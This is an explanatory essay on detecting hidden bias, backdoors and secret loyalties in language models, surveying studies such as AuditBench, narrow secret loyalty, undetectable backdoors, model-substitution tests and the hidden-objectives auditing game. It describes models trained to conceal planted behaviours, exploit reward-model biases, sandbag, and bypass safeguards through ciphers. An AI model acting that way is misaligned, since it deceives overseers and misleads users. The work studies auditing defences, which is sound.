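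A model can pick up state propaganda even if its developer does not want to spread it. Waight and colleagues found a great deal of text from Chinese state media in open training corpora, and showed that commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from it. When they trained an open model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than any survey of answers, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and observed the result. It also complicates the question of intention, since Chinese officials want the text to influence its readers, while an American developer may have collected it along with the rest of the web without noticing.

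### Do models favour their own makers?

Commercial favouritism is easier to test because a researcher can swap company names. In a September 2025 experiment that Tech Trenches describes, researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini to rate job candidates, security tools and medical chatbots. Each model rated options connected with its own company or chief executive higher than equivalent alternatives. Claude showed a similar preference in a word-association test.

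The researchers then told models through the API that a competitor had made them, and the models now favoured that competitor. The effects were large in 11 of 12 conditions.

The result suggests that the models tended to favour whichever company they identified as their maker. If OpenAI had simply trained GPT-4o to prefer OpenAI, the preference should have at least partly survived the new label. The models could have learned this tendency from ordinary text, where people often speak well of their employers, without anyone at the developer intending it.

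A chatbot that can identify its real maker would tend to favour that maker, whatever the reason, which could still mislead customers. A developer that noticed this might choose not to correct it. A tester could use the same method to investigate a preference for Brand A, by telling the model that Brand B's maker had built it. If the model then stopped recommending Brand A, the tester could rule out a fixed preference for the product.

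Not every model flatters its owner. Promptfoo found that Grok 4 judged Musk's companies more harshly than rival models did.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

Tests have placed Grok at almost every point on the political spectrum. In late 2025, PJ Media complained in *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* that it favoured the Democratic side. PJ Media is a conservative site and its test was informal, but more careful research from that year pointed the same way.

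In a Stanford study, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias on 18 of the 30 questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers, reports that respondents judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

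The Washington Post tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Gab's Arya in June 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Grok and Arya, both marketed as conservative alternatives, also leaned left more often than not. Four months later, Convovo's Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers.

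| Test of Grok | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues, Grok 1.5 | Tone of descriptions of political figures | More nationalist than Gemini |
| Stanford, 2025 | How Americans perceived its answers | The most left-wing major model |
| PJ Media, November 2025 | Advice on sample ballots | Favoured Democrats |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Whether it argued one side or both | Left more often than not |
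| Convovo, October 2026, with search | Forced choice of a candidate | 92% Republican |
| Convovo, October 2026, without search | The same choice in 30 races | 27 refusals, three Democrats |

Some of these differences may reflect changes xAI made to Grok, because the tests cover several versions. But the last two rows cover the same version in the same month, so much of the variation can come from how the researchers set up the test. A single row is therefore not enough to establish Grok's true politics, and a difference between two rows is not enough to infer that someone at the company moved it to the right.

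The tests also define balance differently. The Post checked whether an answer gave one side or both, so an accurate answer could look biased when the evidence was one-sided. The Stanford researchers relied on the American public's judgement, which reduces the influence of their own politics but measures how slanted an answer seems rather than whether it is accurate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to measuring distance from a neutral point, because political scientists usually define ideology by the pattern of positions someone takes.

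The results of a company's own tests may also depend on who grades the answers. Anthropic published an evenhandedness comparison in November 2025, using an evaluator it had built. Tech Trenches considers the results favourable to Anthropic, and its suspicion has some basis, since an earlier experiment found that language models tend to prefer their own text. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, behind Grok 4 at 96% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. Buyl and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because each model rated its own descriptions. A model biased towards a leader might have rated its own praise of that leader as neutral.

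Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports that researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted their answers towards the user's politics. A conservative tester and a progressive tester could therefore each get answers that seem to agree with them, even if the developer favoured neither side.

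In a test in Japan, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented voter profiles, and varied each voter's gender, region and policy views across 36,300 answers. By changing one detail at a time, a researcher can separate what a model infers about a voter from any preference it has for a party. The part of the election they studied had eleven parties and let people vote for a party instead of a candidate, so the models had less reason to recommend a tactical vote.

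Even a carefully designed test can go out of date quickly. CyberScoop describes an election study in which Google's AI gave written summaries in the first round but only links in the second when researchers searched in incognito mode. Researchers who tested only in the first round would have published an outdated result.

Some researchers therefore repeat the same questions over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used a fixed set of questions throughout the campaign and, according to Fortune (2025), collected 16 million answers. Fixed questions let the researchers compare answers before and after an update, but they couldn't adapt the questions to follow up on an odd response. Chara Podimata, one of the study's authors, wants such research for every US election. She and her colleagues are also studying chatbots' answers about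 more recent races, but they told Hsu that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

Repeated tests can at least show when a model's behaviour changed. A project called AI Watchman found that GPT-4.1 started refusing some questions about Israel in August 2025, and that GPT-5 started refusing some about medication abortion that September. Tech Trenches reports that no release note mentioned either change. An investigator could use those dates to ask OpenAI what it altered in each month, but an outsider without the company's records couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model, rewritten an instruction or added a filter.

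## What questioning a model can and cannot detect

Tests of political answers mostly look for slants that no one necessarily tried to hide. Someone who plants a behaviour can confine it to a few situations, which an auditor who can only query the model has to guess. Researchers have studied this problem with planted-behaviour models, which they give a hidden behaviour for auditors to look for. The auditors often find behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation but usually miss narrow ones.

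### The size of the search

If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of random prompts, the chance that $n$ prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

A behaviour that appears in 1 prompt in 100 takes about 300 prompts to find, and one that appears in 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. An auditor who sends 300 random prompts and sees nothing can be 95% confident that the behaviour affects less than 1% of such prompts.

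An organisation can feasibly send 300,000 prompts, but somebody has to judge the answers. If the influence shows up in 1 in 100,000 answers, the auditor should expect about three real cases. If the auditor uses another model as the judge and it wrongly flags one innocent answer in 1,000, it will also produce about 300 false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise the behaviour in a single answer, which isn't true of a slight preference. An auditor might repeatedly ask a chatbot to choose between our politician and a rival, swapping their names to control for everything else. If the chatbot chooses our politician 55% of the time instead of 50%, the auditor needs about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the preference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. But if the preference operates in only 1 prompt in 100, and the auditor doesn't know which,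 the politician's overall share falls to 50.05%. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the reduction in the effect, so an effect 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many, or about 8 million.

Correctly guessing who benefits can greatly shorten the search. A behaviour that appears in 1 in 100,000 prompts overall might appear in 1 in 20 of those that mention the politician, and roughly 60 prompts about her would then be enough. An auditor with no particular suspect could send 60 prompts about each of 200 politicians, companies and governments, for a total of 12,000, which is a twenty-fifth of the number needed for the random search. This approach does not shorten the search if the behaviour depends on something unrelated to the beneficiary, such as a code phrase.

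### AuditBench

Most auditors would follow up odd answers and try different approaches rather than send random prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor does this. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained every version not to admit its behaviour when asked.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary answers. Others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation, and a third subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

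Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. The conversations are much closer to the case of our politician. Each behaviour had 3,000 demonstrations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. All the models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, so 3,000 conversations can be enough to teach a behaviour when they make up half of a final training set.

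The auditor was a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, a language model that chooses its own next steps. It could chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool. The table gives the results for chat alone and for four of the tools.

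| What the agent could use | How it works | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | The agent asks questions and follows up | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The agent writes the start of an answer and the model continues it | 51.6% |
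| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |

The helper was another language model, which wrote many varied prompts for the technique and returned all the results together. The three techniques did better than chat and any tool that examined the model's internal calculations when they used the helper, but no better than chat without it. However, an ordinary chat app doesn't let users write the start of the chatbot's answer or remove the chat format, so 35.5% is a better guide to what an outsider could achieve there.

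User sampling worked especially well on the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found the behaviour through chat alone, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When the agent got the model to write messages as a user, many of the invented users claimed to work there. The agent then tested how the model treated staff from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it. This is encouraging because the agent didn't have to guess the trigger, which training had left traces of in the user messages the model wrote.

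Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. The first is that agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's answer, it often supplied opening words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. In 41 of 64 audits, agents with the summaries noticed that a model gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 for agents without them. But they found a model's unusual concern for animals in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries.

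Finally, an agent may see the evidence and misunderstand it, because the correct explanation is much harder to think of than to check. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. With the helper, text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. Among models trained on demonstrations, those most resistant to questioning had an average audit success rate of 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models are probably the best guide to a chatbot that somebody has fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations and tried to protect from auditors.

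Even these figures may overstate the auditor's ability. A real investigator who made ten accusations, one of them correct, wouldn't know which to believe. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better.

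### A loyalty that depends on the user

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, published in May 2026, Lamerton and Roger gave auditors a harder problem. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters) to be loyal to one politician. When a user with extreme views wanted to take drastic action that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

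The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in no more than 1 in 40 when the user was not extreme and no more than 1 in 100 when the user supported a different politician. Random questioning would therefore almost never reveal it.

Lamerton and Roger then varied how much the auditor knew. They wrote prompts for five methods, including asking the model directly, prefilling its answer and letting it write both sides of a conversation. For each combination of model, method and level of knowledge, they collected 30 answers and checked by hand any that seemed to reveal the loyalty. They also used Petri to hold 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge.

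| What the auditor knew | Best result for any hand-written method | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 | No clear difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 | No clear difference |
| When the loyalty activates, but not whom it serves | 0 of 30 | No clear difference |
| Whom it serves, but not when it activates | 5 of 30 (17%) | Little difference |
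| Both | Counted separately, as a check on a known loyalty | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Knowing the politician's name helped the auditor more than knowing the conditions that activated the loyalty. This supports starting with a list of likely beneficiaries, but the benefit was modest. The 17% was for direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model, and most other combinations at that level still produced nothing. In further models, where loyalty examples made up 12.5% or less of the training data, no method got more than 1 answer in 30.

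The prompts may explain part of the failure. The published examples mostly ask the model to reveal a loyalty, and don't recreate the situation in which it would act on one. An auditor could instead pose as an extreme supporter of each candidate on a list. Testing 200 candidates under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider searching every combination impractical and recommend starting with the most plausible ones.

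Checking a particular suspicion is much easier. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model prompts that described the loyalty in full, then repeated them with four other politicians' names. The hand-written methods drew out the loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others. This comparison is needed because leading questions can make a model with no secret loyalty appear to have one. When Petri's prompts described the loyalty in full, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it had received any of the training. Models also falsely confess to secret loyalties when an auditor presses them. In the hand-written tests, a third of the answers that the judging model flagged were false positives.

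Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each of 100 random training conversations was. In the dataset where 12.5% of conversations taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were ones that taught it. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Finding one such conversation can be enough to start an investigation, but these counts are tiny. The conversations also openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them much easier to recognise than 3,000 conversations that were slightly warm towards a politician would be.

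The study also tested only one kind of loyalty, and its largest model is small by current standards. Thirty answers is a small sample, since by the $3/p$ rule a result of 0 in 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. However, the hand-written methods failed in all 105 combinations tested without the politician's name, so the overall failure is more convincing than any single zero result. The results are good evidence that an auditor can miss a narrow loyalty that is easy to trigger for someone who knows how. They provide little evidence about whether an auditor would miss a broad loyalty, which would appear in more conversations and give the auditor more chances to notice it.

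In their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, the researchers conclude that auditors will probably also need to examine a model's training data and weights. However, they tested no method that uses the weights.

### A limit that better questions cannot overcome

Some backdoors may remain beyond any test of a model's answers, even as auditors get better tools. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such backdoors are possible in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

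The bank can test the model as much as it likes. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier, $\tilde h$ the one with the backdoor, and $D$ any test that sends inputs, reads the answers and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. If $D$ runs in a practical amount of time, then

$$\left|\Pr[D^{h}=1]-\Pr[D^{\tilde h}=1]\right|\le\varepsilon(k),$$

where $k$ measures the strength of the key and $\varepsilon(k)$ quickly becomes negligible as $k$ grows. The test therefore raises the alarm about equally often for both classifiers. In fact, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two disagree.

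The proof assumes that the auditor has limited computing power, because someone with unlimited time could search for the key. It also assumes that digital signatures, which people already use to prove who sent a message, are secure. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights and the training data. This stronger result covers only certain simple learning methods and needs further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

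Neither proof is about language models. The first also concerns triggers that only someone with the key can produce. This makes it less relevant to elections, because a chatbot can influence ordinary voters only through its answers to prompts they write, and an auditor can send those prompts too. The proof is more relevant if the person with the key wants to use the model in secret, for example by sending a hidden command to an AI agent inside a government office.

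Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for defences that don't rely on detection. One is for the company to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, including how it chose random numbers. An outside auditor couldn't use this defence without the company's cooperation.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

An audit provides evidence only about the model that answered the auditor's questions. A company could later replace that model or send some users to another one. Resellers have a motive to do this, because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one.

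*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that offer unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. It identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. It then tested 24 endpoints, the connections through which software reaches a particular model, at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with about 37% for the versions sold under its name.

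A fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but not proof. Because resellers, not the developers, ran these services, the study does not suggest that OpenAI or Google swaps models on its own customers. But researchers who used one of these services to study bias in a named model may have published results about a different model.

Auditors have more rigorous tests if they hold a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the copy and to the service. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, because models choose their words partly at random. The test therefore asks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ come from the copy, and $z$ and $z'$ from the service,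 the test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

If two answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at 15, the result is $20+20-30=10$. For identical models, the result should be close to zero. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance produces a result of at least 10.

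In the summer of 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. These differences don't establish dishonesty, since a provider might have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly. The test can also detect fine-tuning, even when the training examples are unrelated to the test prompts. For example, training a model on computer code changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. An auditor with a clean copy of our politician's chatbot might therefore discover, without asking any political questions, that someone had altered it, but would not learn why.

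A provider may be harder to catch if it switches models for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial switching. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for differences in settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, caught nothing under comparable conditions.

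But the new test also failed in one setting. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never caught the 10% switch, even with twice as many requests.

A provider that recognised an auditor could defeat any of these tests by sending the auditor's requests to the model it claims to serve. This is why *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A bigger limitation is that the substitution tests need the claimed model's weights or a trusted source of its answers. For a closed model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, only the developer can supply either.

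### Noticing a silent change

An outsider can still compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with few tokens, using prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words.

The method relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If the model's scores for two words differ by $\delta$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the first word is $e^{\delta/\tau}$ times as likely as the second. Suppose the scores start out equal, and a small update to the weights raises the first word's score by 0.01 relative to the second. At a temperature of 1, the split changes from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000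 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce either word equally often now almost always produces the first.

To find prompts whose answers vary even at the lowest temperature, the auditor sends short random inputs three times each at that setting and keeps those that get different answers. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later checks each prompt three times. A prompt that is still equally likely to get either of two words will get the same word three times by chance a quarter of the time, but all five will do so only about once in a thousand checks.

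Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Checking every hour would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The method does not work on every endpoint. In a larger survey that left out expensive endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of those they tried. The method also can't distinguish political retraining from a harmless software update, or detect influence that was present from the first day. Auditors could probably best use it to decide when to repeat slower tests, such as comparisons between politicians.

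Such an alarm could also help developers. Chauvin and colleagues point out that faults in Anthropic's systems degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

A test of the API may also miss instructions that a company adds only in its app. A simple system prompt changed the behavior of most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested, so auditors need to test the product people use as well as the model behind it.

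### What did the model train on?

An auditor who finds that a chatbot favours the politician still has to determine whether someone trained it to. The usual way to investigate training data from outside is membership inference, in which the auditor checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a particular text or can reproduce it. Either result suggests that the text was in the training data.

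The auditor needs the text first, so this method can't discover 3,000 conversations that nobody outside the company has seen. If an employee leaked one, the auditor could test it, but a positive result would be open to dispute, since a polite, well-written conversation may be predictable because it resembles thousands of others. The method also works only if the model has memorised the text. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) argues that it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which mainly changes how a model behaves and leaves little memory of particular examples.

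Auditors can get better evidence by planting marker text, often called a canary, before training begins. In the simplest version, they publish or upload a distinctive string and later check whether the model has learned it. Chen and colleagues at Google designed a version for reinforcement learning to test whether a company trains on customers' documents after promising not to.

The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and gives good feedback when the chatbot answers them in an odd style, for example with a particular row of emojis. If the company trains on the documents along with the feedback, the model should become more likely to use that style whenever it sees the marker. The auditor measures this with new documents, comparing the probability of the odd style $m$ with and without the marker:

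$$s=\text{average of }\bigl[\log P(m\mid\text{marker})-\log P(m\mid\text{no marker})\bigr].$$

A clearly positive $s$ suggests that the company used the documents. The researchers tested this on two tasks, with 100 small training runs for each, and broke the promise in half of the runs. With markers in 1% of the training examples, they detected 67% of the violations on one task and 60% on the other, and wrongly flagged 10% of the runs without a violation.

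That false-alarm rate is a serious problem if violations are rare. If 1 company in 20 broke its promise, an auditor who tested 1,000 companies would catch about 33 of the 50 violators and wrongly accuse about 95 of the 950 honest ones. Only about a quarter of the accusations would be correct. The method also needs word probabilities, which not every service provides, and marked examples must still make up 1% of the data after the company filters it. Chen and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study.

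Marker text works only for data that an auditor can get into the training set. A customer can mark the documents it uploads, and a newspaper could mark the articles on its website. Neither can mark conversations that the developer's own staff write in favour of a politician, so an outsider would need a witness or access to the records to prove that those conversations exist.

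## What access to data and weights adds

An inspector with access to the developer's files still has to recognise the 3,000 conversations and know that the company has handed over the files it really used.

### The blind auditing game

Anthropic researchers ran the best-known test of inside access, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). They invented 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and taught a language model that these biases were real. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it made no sense, and to answers that gave a chemical element's atomic number in brackets. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited others that the training had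 never rewarded. In effect, its hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, even if that made the answer worse.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three could use the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

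The successful teams searched the training data for text that might explain odd answers. They also made the model speak as a character other than the assistant, which can bypass training that applies mainly to the assistant role. Finally, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal calculations.

The fourth team struggled because an odd ingredient in a recipe looks like an ordinary mistake. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses an open copy of the model, notes that reviewers can't detect the biases from the model's answers alone because the biases are fictional. When the researchers asked this copy a set of audit questions, its answers never revealed what it was doing. But a search of the training data for "chocolate" would turn up documents claiming that reward models score it highly.

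The autoencoder makes a model's activations easier to interpret. At each word, the model holds a long list of numbers, and it represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Each number therefore contributes to many concepts and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that learns to rewrite the list $h$ as a sum of a few entries $d_i$ from a large dictionary,

$$h\approx f_1d_1+f_2d_2+f_3d_3+\dots,$$

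in which almost all the amounts $f_i$ are zero. Many entries turn out to match a recognisable idea, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor can ask the model for a recipe, see which entries are active when chocolate appears, and look up the training texts that activate the same ones. If those texts discuss what reward models prefer, the auditor has a link between the odd answer and the reason for it.

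Four teams is a very small sample. The three winners also had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replaying the game many times with AI agents that start afresh on each attempt. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its first idea, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one example, the agent used the interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The interpretability tools and a search of the data by meaning contributed most to the agent's success. However, Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

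Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record elsewhere. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites several comparisons in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool. In AuditBench, too, the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested did best with tools that don't look inside the model.

A linear probe uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict one thing, such as whether the model is being deceptive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed the model's activations and labelled examples of deception. Such probes might not flag a chatbot that had simply learned to speak warmly of a politician.

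### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer usually keeps the version of a model from before its last round of fine-tuning. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token $v$ after the same text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x).$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web pages, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token is listed. Fine-tuning on text about chocolate might slightly raise the score for "chocolate" on a page about football. The word would still be far too unlikely to appear in an answer, but if its score also rose on hundreds of other unrelated pages, it would stand out in the count.

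One pass on the open copy of the auditing-game model produced words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate", "atomic" and the programming language Kotlin. Multilingual text also brought up colours, which matched an invented bias about colour words in Spanish answers. The researchers knew the list of biases when they matched the words to it. An auditor who didn't would have to guess what words such as "decimal" and "Tech" indicated.

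In the politician example, the count might well include her name. The auditor would then know whom to ask about, though not whether the model had become more or less favourable towards her. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors who lacked the name made no progress. The comparison works only if the earlier version lacks the preference. If somebody had added the conversations in an earlier round, both versions would have it.

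Auditors also have to avoid flagging harmless models, which the original game didn't test. According to Kocher and colleagues, auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had to tell two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks from three harmless decoys. They classified only one of the five correctly.

### Reading the fine-tuning data

An AI auditor can read a whole fine-tuning dataset, which a human inspector rarely has time to do. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested this approach for use by companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They made five harmless models and eight malicious ones whose fine-tuning datasets passed ordinary content filters. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, giving it a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. The table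 shows how many audits of malicious models scored above a threshold set to allow a given rate of false alarms.

| What the agent could use | Caught, at 1% false alarms | Caught, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models from before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and the dataset | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test of harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
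| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models without access to the data was almost useless, because most of them misbehaved only in response to a code or trigger that the agent could learn from the data. For instance, once the agent had seen examples of a cipher, it could write a harmful request in that cipher and read the reply. Summaries helped it find an attack that made up only 1% of a dataset.

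The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single audit. This probably explains why detection falls to 4.2% with one tool fewer. The detection rates of around 60% at a 5% false-alarm rate are more reliable. Some false alarms were also partly justified, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Pooling ten audits that used only the questions and the dataset caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

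The agent was worst at detecting subliminal learning, where the data are only lists of numbers. Ye and colleagues show that ordinary-looking text can be nearly as hard to judge. One of their datasets consists of everyday questions and answers with nothing about distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

The test of machine-learning specialists was easier than a real inspection. The 21 people whose answers counted knew that each dataset caused at least one of eight listed behaviours, and many datasets caused several, so guessing would have been right half the time. Counting only the behaviour the researchers had aimed for, the specialists scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing, and the best language model scored 57%. That model scored 86% when any listed behaviour the dataset caused counted as correct, but much of the increase came from answering "resisting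 shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. In a harder version, another model had four guesses to name the side effect without a list, and all four were wrong for 19% of the full collection. Every dataset had a side effect, so the study gives no rate of false alarms.

The 3,000 conversations should be easier to find than these datasets, because they mention the person they favour. An inspector could extract every conversation about any politician, have a model rate how warm each one is, and compare the averages. This could work even if no single conversation looked suspicious. If the typical difference were a fifth of the normal spread in ratings, about 400 conversations on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real developer's data, and it would fail if the staff had removed every visible reference to the politician,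 as Draganov and colleagues did for Reagan.

### Fine-tuning as a probe

If the data have gone missing, an inspector with the weights can still experiment on a copy of the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a behaviour, but shows it only in rare conditions, needs just a small push to show it everywhere. The inspector writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the copy on them, but lets only a small random share $p$ of the trainable weights change. The result is then compared with unrestricted fine-tuning on the same examples:

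$$R=\frac{\text{strength of the behaviour when a share } p \text{ can change}}{\text{strength when all can change}}.$$

Suppose the suspect model scores 60 out of 100 with restricted training and 80 without restrictions, so $R$ is 0.75. If a similar model known to be clean scores 10 and 80, its $R$ is about 0.13, and the gap suggests the suspect model had a head start.

The researchers built five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of leading prompt failed to distinguish these models from clean versions. When only 5% of the weights could change during training, each model learned its own behaviour faster than its clean counterpart did. When the researchers instead compared the five with each other, the method identified the right behaviour in four but missed the fifth model's tendency to leave tasks unfinished.

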